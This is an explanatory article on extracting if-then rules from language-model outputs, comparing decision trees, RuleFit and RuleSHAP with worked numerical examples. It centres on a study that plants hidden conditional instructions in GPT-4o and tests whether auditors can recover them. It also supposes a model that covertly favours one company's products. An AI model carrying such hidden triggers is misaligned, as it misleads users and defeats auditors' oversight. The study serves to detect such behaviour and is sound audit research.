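# Extracting rules to explain language model outputs: how rule-based surrogates compare with decision trees and RuleFit

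## What it means to explain a language model's outputs with rules

Rule extraction is a way to explain a machine-learning model that is too complicated to read directly. A researcher records the model's inputs and outputs, then fits short if-then rules to them that a person can check. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025; "XAI" means explainable AI) applies this method to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, using its explanations of 8,846 topics related to climate, health and gender equality. In plain words, one of the resulting rules is that if a topic is uncommon and people view it positively, the explanation is longer.

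The words "common" and "positive" in the rule stand for numeric ratings. GPT-4o itself rated every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties, including how common the topic is and how positively web texts discuss it, and Sovrano divided the ratings by five. The rule's condition is common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5, so it covers topics rated 1 or 2 for commonness and 3 or more for positivity. A topic in the exact middle of the positivity scale therefore counts as "positive". This rule was by far the most important of the rules about length, with an importance score of about 2,006, compared with 111 for the next.

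An auditor, meaning anyone who has to check how a model behaves without having built it, could use such a rule immediately. The rule is a prediction, so the auditor can test it by picking new topics that meet the condition, asking the model for explanations and counting the characters. If the prediction holds, somebody has to decide whether it matters; Sovrano treats very long answers as a possible source of information overload. The operator could then add an instruction to be brief only for those topics. None of these steps requires access to the model's internals.

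Sovrano planted this rule, however, so it does not describe GPT-4o as OpenAI supplies it. A small program looked up each topic's ratings and added an instruction to write several paragraphs whenever commonness was 2 or lower and positivity was 3 or higher. The extraction method then returned the same condition, which counts as a success only because Sovrano knew the right answer in advance. Without any planted instruction, the most salient rule about length linked longer text to common topics rather than uncommon ones. Sovrano advises treating extracted rules as "audit hypotheses" that still need targeted tests.

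### Black boxes, rules and surrogates

In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) define a black box as a complex model whose predictions a person cannot easily trace to reasons. They apply the term even to a linear model if it uses very many features. A large language model fits this definition, and outsiders can often see only its prompts and replies.

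A rule is an if-then statement whose condition consists of one or more simple tests joined by "and". Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, write the condition as a product of indicators, where an indicator I(·) equals 1 if the test inside it holds and 0 if it fails. For the GPT-4o rule this gives

r(topic) = I(common ≤ 0.5) × I(positive > 0.5)

A single failed test makes the product 0, so r equals 1 only for topics that pass both. Friedman and Popescu give an example rule with three tests (age from 18 to under 34, single or cohabiting, living in rented housing) that picks out people who are more likely to go to bars and night clubs. The "then" part of a rule can be a label, such as "harmful", or an increase or decrease in a number, such as length.

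A surrogate is a simple, readable model that stands in for the black box. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, state the fitting problem as a minimisation. Let b be the black box, w a candidate from some class of readable models (decision trees of depth three, say), and S a measure of the mismatch between two outputs. The surrogate is the w that minimises

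(1/|X|) Σ S(w(x), b(x)), summed over the inputs x in a set X

Ordinary training has the same form, except that the true answer y replaces b(x). A decision tree fitted to confirmed diagnoses therefore models disease, but if it is fitted to a neural network's diagnoses, it models the network. In the code printed in *ReasonX* (2026), a system for querying explanations, the only change needed is to have the network relabel the training data before fitting the tree.

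The choice of X determines the scope of the explanation. If X represents the whole range of inputs, the surrogate is a global explanation and describes how the model behaves in general. If X contains only variations on one input, the surrogate is local and describes the model's behaviour only near that input. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a local explanation from a language model that judges whether prompts are harmful. The judge had wrongly labelled as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. In the explanation, the cutting off of heads and the distressing imagery count towards the label, while the culinary context and the genuine inquiry count against it. This explains one decision but not how the judge would label a question about butchering a chicken, which is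 the sort of case a global explanation has to cover.

### Faithful to the model, or right about the world

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate's output matches the model's output, while accuracy is the share on which an output matches the truth. For numerical outputs such as length, closeness replaces an exact match. The two measures can differ completely, as the four cases below show. The first prompt follows Gajcin and colleagues' fish example; the other three prompts and the surrogate are invented. The surrogate has one rule, which outputs "harmful" if the prompt mentions cutting something off and "harmless" otherwise.

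| What the prompt asks about | True label | Judge's label | Surrogate's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off fish heads for a meal | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Cutting off a dead branch | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| Cutting off a neighbour's heating to frighten them | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Baking bread | harmless | harmless | harmless |

The surrogate matches the judge in all four cases, so its fidelity is 100%. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as the judge's. If we add a second test to the rule, "and a person would suffer", the new surrogate gets every label right, but its fidelity drops to 50%. It is a better harm detector but a worse explanation of this judge, because it no longer reproduces the fault an auditor would want to find.

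A surrogate with perfect fidelity may still rely on a property that the black box ignores, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose most uncommon topics are also technical. A rule about technicality would then predict GPT-4o's longer explanations almost as well as the planted rule, but it would name the wrong property. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They compared twelve ways of replacing a forest with something readable, across 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets, and no method came first on every criterion. For numerical predictions, SLIM was the best overall at reproducing the forest's outputs, while NH and SIRUS stood out for structural similarity, meaning roughly that they relied on the same variables as the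 forest. The researchers conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

### Where surrogate rules came from

Extracting rules from trained models goes back to work on neural networks in the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a trained network as a black box. An ordinary tree runs short of examples as it branches, since every split divides the data. TREPAN could generate new examples that belonged on a given branch and have the network classify them, so that each split was based on at least 1,000 examples. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that a single tree imitating a complex model must grow too deep and large to read. Friedman and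 Popescu's RuleFit takes many small trees, turns every node into a separate rule and uses regression to select the useful ones. RuleFit was designed for general prediction, and Sovrano's RuleSHAP builds on it.

Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity, which is how often the extracted tree agrees with the network. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and they agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a data set of promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the network was right 90.6% of the time and the tree 87.6%, but they agreed on only 85.7% of cases. If each task has just two possible answers, exactly one of the pair is right whenever they disagree, so we can calculate how often the tree repeats the network's mistakes. It repeats about 90% of them for heart disease and about 40% for promoters. The promoter tree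 is therefore a much poorer guide to where its network goes wrong, even though it is more accurate than the heart-disease tree. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, measures this quantity directly by reporting fidelity separately on the cases the network gets wrong, which seems the right figure to ask for when the purpose is finding faults.

### Why language models are harder

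Decision trees and rule ensembles work on tables of numbers, splitting each column at a threshold such as age 34 or the upper limit of a blood test. Text has to be converted to such a table first, and the obvious way is to give every word its own column. Ramon and colleagues explain that any one word occurs in few documents, so a rule about it covers few cases and the surrogate may need hundreds of rules. The rules are also hard to interpret because they show words without their context. Other sparse data has the same problems. In one set of Facebook "likes" that they describe, the average user had liked 170 of 55,814 pages.

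A second difficulty is that surrogates of the kind described here cannot reproduce prose. When a judge returns one of a few labels, checking whether a surrogate's label matches is trivial. But GPT-4o's explanation of air pollution is several paragraphs long, so the researcher has to choose something to measure, such as length, reading difficulty or sentiment, and the rules can only concern what the researcher chose. If a model tended to recommend one company's products, a rule about length would not reveal it. Sovrano acknowledges as a limitation that the method needs a predefined scheme for turning suspected behaviours into scores.

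Some applications avoid most of this problem. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes prompting a language model systematically and fitting a surrogate to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. The inputs include blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney disease, which a doctor would already record as numbers or yes-or-no facts.

Nobody normally knows the true rule behind a language model's outputs. OpenAI has no list of the rules GPT-4o follows, and the model may not follow rules that could be listed. In a four-row table, a reader can check by eye whether a surrogate matches the judge's decisions, but has no comparable way to check whether an extracted rule states the actual basis for those decisions. Sovrano gives the lack of a known true rule as the reason for planting rules.

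### What counts as evidence for a rule

Researchers have responded with several kinds of study. Each kind addresses a different question, so a good result in one does not rule out a bad result in another.

Planting a rule lets researchers check whether the method found the right one. Sovrano counts an extracted rule as an exact match only if it concerns the same output measure, tests the same properties and uses equivalent thresholds. A rule with common ≤ 0.7 in place of common ≤ 0.5 fails, even if most of the same topics satisfy it, so Sovrano also scores how much the two sets of topics overlap. These experiments are limited because the planted rule was written as an explicit instruction, and habits that a model picks up in training may not follow such precise conditions.

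Agreement studies measure how often the surrogate matches the model, without testing whether it found the right rule. They work on unmodified models. For example, Gajcin and colleagues extracted rules from judges on seven collections of prompts used to test harm detection. Interpreting agreement results requires knowing the mix of labels. If a judge calls 95 prompts out of 100 harmless, a surrogate that calls everything harmless has a fidelity of 95% but explains nothing.

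Agreement measured on one sample of prompts might differ on the next thousand. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) addresses this with an algorithm called TREPAC. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the tree's rate of disagreement with the model stays below a limit, with a probability, both chosen in advance. TREPAC uses PAC theory to estimate how many examples the model must label and how many nodes the tree may have. The paper applies it to language models based on BERT, an older and smaller type of model than GPT-4o. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't cover new kinds of prompts.

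Whether changing the condition named in a rule changes the model's behaviour is a separate question that only an intervention can answer. In the medical setting, the experiment is easy to describe: a researcher raises the blood pressure in the prompt, keeps the patient's other details the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. The experiment is harder for the rule about topics, because a researcher can't change how common a topic is without changing the topic itself. If an obscure disease is replaced with a familiar one, a longer or shorter answer could come from the new subject or from its familiarity.

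## Turning text into features that rules can use

Every test in a rule refers to a column in the rule learner's table, and for a topic such as air pollution, someone has to invent the columns. If a trigger has no column, no rule can include it, even with a better algorithm or more topics in the table.

Suppose a model writes longer answers whenever a topic's name includes a country, and the table has no column for country names but does have one for how much a topic varies between regions. Topics that name a country probably also vary more between regions, so the learner may well produce a rule about regional variation instead, without any warning that it has done so.

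How well a learner can find this invented trigger depends on the kind of column. With one column per word, it would need a separate rule for Kenya, another for Peru and so on. If somebody has grouped the words, a single column for country names is enough. A scored property, which Sovrano uses, replaces the wording with a rating of some quality of the text. One rule can then cover thousands of topics, but it is only as reliable as the ratings. In systems that look up documents before answering, a column can record whether a particular document was present, so a rule can identify an influential source but not the passage that mattered. Readings of a model's internal activity might pick up a trigger nobody had thought of, but they require access to that activity, and somebody still has to work out what each reading represents.

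### From a topic to eleven ratings

Sovrano had the five audited models generate the study's topics, asking each for at least 60 topics for every combination of subject area (climate action, health or gender equality), property and score from 1 to 5, which makes 9,900 topics per model. Sovrano chose 60 using a power analysis, a calculation of how much data a study needs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

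Lists this long contain repeats, and one idea listed under several names would count as several pieces of evidence. Sovrano therefore used a small language model to convert each topic into a vector and removed any topic whose cosine similarity to another was above 0.9. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.) This left between 4,180 topics (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 10,544 (Llama 3.1 8B). Because each model has its own topics and ratings, identically worded rules from two models can cover different topics.

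The model then rates every topic on the eleven properties below. The examples are Sovrano's.

| Property | What a high rating means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptually dense | many abstract, interlinked ideas | quantum mechanics |
| Technically complicated | specialised terms and methods | blockchain technology |
| Common | widely discussed and understood | smartphones |
| Socially controversial | divided opinions | gun control |
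| Unambiguous | the same meaning everywhere | basic arithmetic |
| Positive | favourable language | medical breakthroughs |
| Negative | critical language | political corruption |
| Neutral | little emotion or judgement | the chemical properties of water |
| Geographically variable | different meaning or relevance by region | electric vehicle adoption |
| Interdisciplinary | several fields involved | AI in healthcare |
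| Variable over time | changing meaning or relevance | public opinion on cannabis |

Each prompt refers to "the texts in the whole web" on the topic. The model doesn't search the web, so its rating is based on what it learned in training. It must give the number first and then a very short reason. Language models write from left to right, so the reason cannot have influenced the number.

A five-point scale can be cut in four places, so each property allows eight tests ("at most" or "more than" at each cut), and the table's 11 properties allow 88. There are 3,520 ways to combine two tests on different properties, and the planted rule about uncommon, positive topics is one of them. One column per word would allow far more tests. Having fewer makes the rules readable but leaves a great deal that they cannot express.

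### From an answer to seven scores

Next the model receives the request "Explain", followed by the topic, and seven scores summarise its answer. Four of them need no language model as judge. Length is a count of characters. The Gunning-Fog index estimates reading difficulty, and its standard formula is

0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The sentiment and subjectivity scores come from two publicly available classifiers, smaller models trained to label text as positive or negative and as subjective or objective. The language model produces the other three scores by rating the explanation from 1 to 5 for framing effects (wording that tilts the reader's view), oversimplification and information overload.

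One topic on GPT-3.5 Turbo's list is child marriage, which the model rated 1 for positive and 4 for negative. These ratings become 0.2 and 0.8 in the table. The model's explanation has four sentences, about 590 characters, a Gunning-Fog index of about 17, and a sentiment score of −0.777. For the dance workout Zumba, which the model rated 4 for positive and 2 for negative, the sentiment score is 0.487. After this step, the rule learner uses only such numbers, not the text.

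However, these scores can reflect a text's subject as well as the writer's attitude. The explanation of child marriage mentions domestic violence and poor health, and any factual account of the practice would probably get a negative score. Subjectivity scores have a similar problem. GPT-4o's explanation of faults in neurovascular coupling, the link between brain activity and blood flow, scored 0.594 for subjectivity, while its explanation of charity shop purchases scored 0. Sovrano points to evaluative words such as "crucial" and "adequate" in the medical text. But "an adequate supply of oxygen" is ordinary medical language, so a rule about subjectivity may partly describe how the classifier scores technical vocabulary.

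### Do topics with equal scores get similar answers?

A researcher would ideally ask the model about a topic with a commonness of 2, a positivity of 5 and average ratings on everything else. But a language model can't take a row of ratings as input, so the researcher has to use real topics instead. Sovrano therefore assumes that topics with the same eleven ratings get answers with similar scores, so one topic can stand in for another.

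Eleven five-point ratings have almost 49 million possible combinations, and GPT-4o's list has only 8,846 topics, so most combinations have no topic. A rule that tests just two properties has much more data to support it, because two ratings have only 25 combinations. Each combination has about 350 topics on average, although the real distribution is uneven.

Sovrano accepts that the assumption can fail, since language models do not always answer the same request in the same way, and wants every extracted rule to be backed by what the paper calls a correlation certificate. This is a measured association between one input rating and one output score, with a significance test that becomes stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation would be a poor choice because it measures only linear relationships. If answers were longest for topics in the middle of a scale,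 the correlation could be zero despite an obvious pattern.

Sovrano instead uses distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007) introduced in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances*. It measures whether topics with dissimilar ratings also tend to have dissimilar answers, in whatever direction the answers differ. It runs from 0 to 1, and for a whole population it is 0 only if ratings and answers are independent.

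Three invented topics illustrate the calculation. They are rated 1, 3 and 5 for interdisciplinarity, and their answers are 500, 1,500 and 500 characters long.

1. Write down the distance between every pair of topics, once for ratings and once for lengths. The rating distances are 2, 2 and 4. The length distances are 1,000, 1,000 and 0.
2. Put each set of distances in a 3 × 3 grid. From every entry subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole grid. Call the results A for ratings and B for lengths.
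3. Multiply matching entries and add them up. The squared distance correlation is ΣAB / √(ΣA² × ΣB²), which here is 0.316.
4. Take the square root, which is 0.56.

The Pearson correlation of the same numbers is exactly 0. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010), a later paper on the method, reports simulations in which the distance-based test detected relationships that rise and then fall better than standard alternatives did. Small samples can produce sizeable values by chance, so a figure like 0.56 from three topics would mean nothing without a significance test.

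With thousands of topics, by contrast, even very weak associations become significant. Among 8,846 topics, a Pearson correlation of about 0.035 would pass at p < 0.001, so the size of a certificate matters more than its p-value. A certificate also doesn't test Sovrano's assumption directly, because commonness and length could be clearly associated overall even if topics with identical ratings got answers of very different lengths. A more direct check would be to group topics that share the relevant ratings and report how much their answers vary.

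### Ratings from the model under audit

When the audited model rates its own inputs, the ratings may be unstable or wrong. Sovrano tested stability on 80 topics by varying the wording of the rating prompts. Exact consensus across the variants was 0.875, and agreement within one point was 0.998. The mean Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of ratings rank the topics and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.703. The correlation can be this low despite high agreement if most topics get the same one or two ratings, because a few small changes can then reorder the topics considerably.

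A one-point change in a rating matters if it crosses a rule's threshold, as a move from 2 to 3 for commonness would. If each rating independently had a 0.875 chance of staying the same when the prompt was reworded, both ratings in a two-test rule would stay the same for about 77% of topics. Fewer than the remaining 23% would move in or out of the rule, because many of the changes would not cross a threshold. Rewording doesn't affect the planted-rule experiments, because the planting program and the rule learner use the same stored ratings. It would matter to an auditor who rated new topics with slightly different prompts.

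Sovrano treats the ratings as the model's opinions rather than as measurements of the web, and argues that their correlation with the answers shows they are not random. This is enough for planted rules, because the trigger is a condition on the ratings themselves and exists whether or not they are accurate. It is less adequate for an unmodified model. If such a model were unjustifiably favourable to a widely criticised fertiliser, it would rate the web's treatment of it as positive and then explain it in positive terms, which fits a harmless-looking rule that positive topics get positive explanations. Ratings from an independent source would show a negative topic with a positive explanation, which is the mismatch an auditor needs to find.

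The three judge scores raise a similar concern, because the model that wrote an explanation also assesses it. Sovrano treats these scores as secondary and interprets them only where they agree with the scores computed without a judge. Agreement was good between framing effects and subjectivity (Spearman correlation of about 0.79) and reasonable between information overload and length (about 0.60). It was weakest for oversimplification, which correlated at about 0.36 with subjectivity and 0.23 with the Gunning-Fog index.

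The last of those figures is odd because explanations the judge rated as oversimplified were, if anything, harder to read. One of Sovrano's examples suggests a reason. Under a planted instruction to be brief, the explanation of "Age and Gender Parity Measures" was a single sentence of 26 words and 176 characters. It leaves out almost everything about the subject, yet its Gunning-Fog index is about 20, higher than for the four-sentence explanation of child marriage, because the sentence is long and full of long words. The judge and the index may both be working properly but measuring different things, in which case their agreement is weak evidence for either.

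### Triggers outside the list

The limit on vocabulary is harder to address. Every trigger that Sovrano planted was a condition on the eleven ratings, so the correct rule could always be written with the table's columns. Success at recovering these rules therefore shows only how well an algorithm finds a trigger that its table can express. An auditor of an unmodified model can't be sure that the table has the columns needed to express the correct rule.

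One remedy is to let a language model suggest new columns, as Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) do in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*. In one of their tasks, arithmetic with whole numbers up to 299, a language model inspects batches of problems that the audited model got right and wrong. It then proposes yes-or-no tests that might separate them, such as whether the first number is divisible by 3 or the result lies between 175 and 200. The researchers score each test by how well it separates successes from failures, can discard weak or near-duplicate ones, and add the best to a few tests they wrote by hand. A program can compute the answer to each test, so these columns do not have the stability problem of ratings.

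Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may still be poor if the enlarged vocabulary misses the true triggers. Their procedure also needs examples of both outcomes to compare. These are easy to get in arithmetic, because anyone can check whether a sum is right. They would be harder to get for a model that recommended one company's products only in rare circumstances, because the sample might not include any of those recommendations.

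## How decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP produce rules

Decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP each take a table of ratings and scores and choose a few conditions from the thousands that the columns allow. An example table small enough to check by hand shows how their choices differ.

The table has 25 invented topics, one for each pair of commonness and positivity ratings from 1 to 5. An answer is long (scored 1) if commonness is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, which holds for six topics, and otherwise short (scored 0). Sovrano planted the same condition in GPT-4o, but this table has no noise or other properties. Sovrano's scale runs from 0.2 to 1. With thresholds halfway between neighbouring values, the rule to find is common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5.

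### How a tree grows

A regression tree starts with all 25 topics in one group and predicts their average score, 0.24, for each. The total squared error is 6 × 0.76² + 19 × 0.24² = 4.56. The algorithm then tries every cut on every property. Each cut splits the topics into two groups, and the algorithm predicts each group's own average. It keeps the cut that lowers the total squared error most. Mairhöfer and colleagues describe this criterion for CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm. The table shows the drop in squared error for all eight possible first cuts.

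| Cut between ratings | On commonness | On positivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.16 | 0.96 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The tree therefore splits on commonness first, between 2 and 3. This separates 15 common topics, which all have short answers, from 10 uncommon ones, six of which have long answers. The remaining error is 2.40, all of it among the uncommon topics, and splitting those on positivity between 2 and 3 removes it. The finished tree has three end groups, or leaves, and the path to one of them is exactly the rule.

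The tree splits on commonness first only because 10 topics pass that test, while 15 pass the test on positivity, so splitting on commonness separates out more short answers at once. The planted rule requires both tests equally, so the order of splits is a poor guide to which property matters more.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also note that CART can favour properties with many possible cuts, because these have more chances of producing a large drop. Sovrano's eleven ratings have four possible cuts each, so none has this advantage. In a table that mixed ratings with yes-or-no columns, the ratings would have it.

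### How a short rule gets lost

Suppose a third property, interdisciplinarity, also affects length. The table now lists every pair of ratings twice, once with an interdisciplinarity rating of 2 and once with a 3, which makes 50 topics. Long answers score 1 when the interdisciplinarity rating is 2 and 1.2 when it is 3, and all other answers still score 0.

The first two splits stay the same. But the leaf for uncommon, positive topics now contains six scores of 1 and six of 1.2, so it has a squared error of 0.12, and a cut on interdisciplinarity removes that error. The tree ends up with four leaves:

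- common > 0.5
- common ≤ 0.5 and positive ≤ 0.5
- common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5 and interdisciplinary ≤ 0.5
- common ≤ 0.5 and positive > 0.5 and interdisciplinary > 0.5

The two-test rule is no longer on the list, although it still accounts for nearly all the variation in length. It is now at an interior node of the tree, the one that the last split divided, so only a method that turns interior nodes as well as leaves into rules will extract it.

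This matters more with real data, where splitting on one of thousands of noisy topics nearly always lowers the error slightly. A tree therefore usually keeps splitting until it reaches its maximum depth or minimum group size, and the paths to its leaves include tests that have little to do with the main pattern.

### RuleFit: many trees, then a selection

RuleFit first grows hundreds of small trees by boosting, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Friedman and Popescu got the best results when they added only about 1% of each tree's prediction to the running total. They also grow each tree on a different random subsample so that the trees vary.

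Every node except the root then becomes a rule. Friedman and Popescu state that this includes interior nodes, so a tree with t leaves produces 2(t − 1) rules. The four-leaf tree above produces six, including the two-test rule.

RuleFit next builds a matrix with a row for each topic and a column for each rule, containing 1 where the rule fires and 0 where it does not. For the 50-topic table, the rows are of four kinds:

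| Topics | Uncommon | Common | Uncommon, not positive | Uncommon, positive | Uncommon, positive, interdisciplinary ≤ 0.5 | Uncommon, positive, interdisciplinary > 0.5 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 topics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 topics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 topics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 topics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

Finally, a LASSO regression gives each rule a coefficient. It chooses the intercept a₀ and the coefficients a₁ to a_K that minimise

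Σ L(yᵢ, a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(xᵢ)) + λ Σ |aₖ|

The first part measures the prediction error over all topics i, using a loss L such as the squared error. The second part penalizes large coefficients, with weight λ. This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and RuleFit discards the corresponding rules. In Friedman and Popescu's simulations, only about 10% of the candidates typically kept a non-zero coefficient. The remaining list can still be long, since 500 trees with six leaves each produce 5,000 candidates.

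The LASSO penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is why the two-test rule "uncommon, positive" does well when it is available. Giving that rule a coefficient of 1 and its extension with interdisciplinary > 0.5 a coefficient of 0.2 predicts all 50 lengths exactly, with coefficients that add up to 1.2. Without the two-test rule, the coefficients of an exact prediction add up to at least 2.2. The LASSO therefore favors a general rule plus a small correction, which is also how a person would probably describe the pattern.

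Friedman and Popescu also include each original property in the regression as a linear term, because rules approximate straight-line relationships poorly. They say these terms help less when properties take few distinct values. The objective Sovrano gives for RuleFit contains only rules, but omitting the linear terms probably matters little with five-point ratings.

To rank the surviving rules, RuleFit uses the importance score

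I(r) = |w| × √(s(1 − s))

where w is the rule's coefficient and s is its support. In the 25-topic table the planted rule has a support of 6/25 = 0.24, so the square root is 0.427, and with a coefficient of 1 its importance is also 0.427. The square root is the standard deviation of the rule's column. It is largest, at 0.5, for a rule that fires on half the topics, and close to 0 for one that fires on almost none or almost all of them.

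The regression also puts rare rules at a disadvantage. Friedman and Popescu deliberately leave the columns as 0s and 1s instead of rescaling them to the same standard deviation before fitting, which penalises rules that depend on only a few observations. For example, a penalty might be just strong enough to shrink the planted rule's coefficient from 1 to 0.9. If only one of the 25 topics had a long answer, the same penalty would shrink the coefficient of that topic's rule from 1 to about 0.53. This is sensible protection against flukes when the aim is prediction, but a drawback for an auditor looking for misbehaviour on a handful of topics.

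### Leaves or all nodes?

Not everyone follows Friedman and Popescu's convention. In *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees*, Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta (2024) say that a decision tree gives one rule per leaf. They describe RuleFit as turning each path through a tree into a rule, without specifying whether a path may stop at an interior node. Developers can also adopt a convention without choosing it when they reuse code. The Python library pyexplainer, for instance, reuses RuleFit code from another public repository.

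In the language-model study, Sovrano writes that a path from root to leaf defines a rule. Taken literally, this excludes shorter rules that end at interior nodes. Yet the two-test rule ranks first among the rules that RuleSHAP extracted for GPT-4o's explanation length, and the same rule with the extra test interdisciplinary > 0.5 ranks third, with an importance of about 101. These rules cannot both come from leaves of one tree, because they overlap and each topic ends up in only one leaf. They must have come either from an interior node and a node below it, or from different trees. With 300 trees, both are possible, so the list doesn't show which convention the code follows.

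Small trees can also produce short rules as leaves. Friedman and Popescu draw the number of leaves at random for each tree so that the candidates include both simple and complex rules. With an average of four leaves, their formula gives about 24% of trees three leaves, and the planted rule can be a leaf in a three-leaf tree. RuleSHAP's trees can go five levels deep, which allows up to 32 leaves, so it would lose more short rules if it took rules only from leaves.

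The convention also matters for judging single decision trees, which recovered none of Sovrano's planted rules exactly. If the rules came only from the leaves, some of the planted rules may have appeared at interior nodes and been missed. The code that converts trees into rules would show which nodes were used.

### Why the LASSO's choice is unstable

Candidate rules from hundreds of similar trees overlap heavily, and the LASSO has little basis for choosing between near-duplicates. If two rules apply to exactly the same topics, the error and the penalty are the same whether one rule gets a coefficient of 1 and the other 0, or each gets 0.5.

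Near-duplicates are more common, and a very small number of topics can then determine which rule wins. Suppose five of the six long-answer topics in the 25-topic table are technical. The planted rule and an extended rule that adds "and technical" differ on only one topic, and their columns have a correlation of 0.89. With clean data, the planted rule wins. But if the model gives the sixth topic a short answer, the extended rule fits perfectly and the planted rule does not. A larger table reduces the influence of any single topic, but it also lets the trees produce more rules that differ on only a few topics.

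Taking rules only from leaves adds another source of ties. Exactly one leaf rule applies to each topic, so the columns from one tree always add up to 1, the same as the intercept column. In the 50-topic table, the regression can start from a length of 0 and add 1 or 1.2 for the two kinds of uncommon, positive topic. It can also start from a length of 1, subtract 1 for common topics and for uncommon topics that are not positive, and add 0.2 for the more interdisciplinary of the rest. Both versions predict every length exactly, and in both the absolute values of the rule coefficients add up to 2.2. They give a reader quite different explanations, because the first lists the conditions for long answers and the second mostly lists the conditions for short ones.

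For the same reason, a rule's importance score depends on the other rules in the regression. Friedman and Popescu note that a predictor with no influence on the outcome can become useful if it correlates with an important predictor that is missing. When the correct rule is not among the candidates, the regression will assign its importance to something similar.

Nalenz and Villani (2018), in *Tree Ensembles with Rule Structured Horseshoe Regularization*, replace RuleFit's LASSO penalty with a horseshoe prior, which strongly shrinks the coefficients of noise rules and leaves strong signals almost unchanged. This should reduce clutter, although no penalty can distinguish two rules that apply to the same topics. The *xrf* package on R-universe can remove overlaps between rules. That would make the effects easier to add up, but it could split a short rule into pieces wherever a longer version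 of it exists.

### What SHAP adds

RuleSHAP tries to help RuleFit by telling it beforehand which properties matter. (The name has two owners. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity by integrating Bayesian regression, tree ensembles*, and Shapley values, use it for a Bayesian method that finds risk factors in health data and puts statistical uncertainty on their effects. Sovrano's method is a separate one.)

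SHAP divides a prediction among its input features. It starts from a set of reference values, called the background, and switches the features one by one to the values of the topic under study. It credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Because this credit can depend on the order of switching, a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

Sovrano uses the lowest value of every property as the background. In the 25-topic table, this is a topic with commonness 1 and positivity 1, which has a short answer. A topic rated 5 on both properties also has a short answer.

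1. If commonness is switched first, the pair goes from (1, 1) to (5, 1) and the score stays at 0. Switching positivity leads to (5, 5), and the score is still 0. Neither property gets any credit.
2. If positivity is switched first, the pair goes from (1, 1) to (1, 5) and the score rises to 1. Switching commonness brings it back to 0. Positivity gets +1 and commonness gets −1.
3. The averages are +0.5 for positivity and −0.5 for commonness.

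For the six topics with long answers, all the credit goes to positivity because the background already counts as uncommon. For topics with a positivity of 1 or 2, both values are 0.

These values describe single topics, so RuleSHAP has to combine them into one weight per property. This is its first change to RuleFit. For each property it takes the absolute Shapley values over all topics and adds their standard deviation to their mean:

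total = mean(|ρ|) + std(|ρ|)

It then divides each total by the sum of all the totals, so the weights add up to 1. In the example, commonness has a total of 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42 and positivity has 0.42 + 0.39 = 0.81, so their weights are about 0.34 and 0.66. The tree ranked commonness above positivity. The weights are unequal because of the background used here. A background with high commonness and low positivity would give both properties the same weight.

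Adding the standard deviation to the mean raises the scores of properties that matter a lot for only a few topics. If a property has a Shapley value of 1 for one topic in a hundred and 0 for the rest, its mean is 0.01, but adding the standard deviation brings the total to about 0.11. Sovrano reports that this sum ranked the relevant properties better than the mean or the maximum did. That comparison used planted triggers, so Sovrano's other tests on planted triggers may slightly overstate how well the sum works.

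### Stand-ins for topics that do not exist

Computing Shapley values requires outputs for mixed sets of ratings, some from the topic and some from the background. The 25-topic table contains every combination, but a real list of topics lacks most of them. RuleSHAP therefore finds the real topic whose eleven ratings are closest to the mixture by straight-line distance, and uses the score of that topic's answer. It breaks ties at random.

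Child marriage, for example, has a negativity rating of 4. To measure that rating's contribution, SHAP needs the output for a topic with a negativity of 1 and otherwise the same ratings. The list probably has no such topic. The closest one may differ in several other ratings as well as in subject, and SHAP will attribute any resulting change in the output to negativity.

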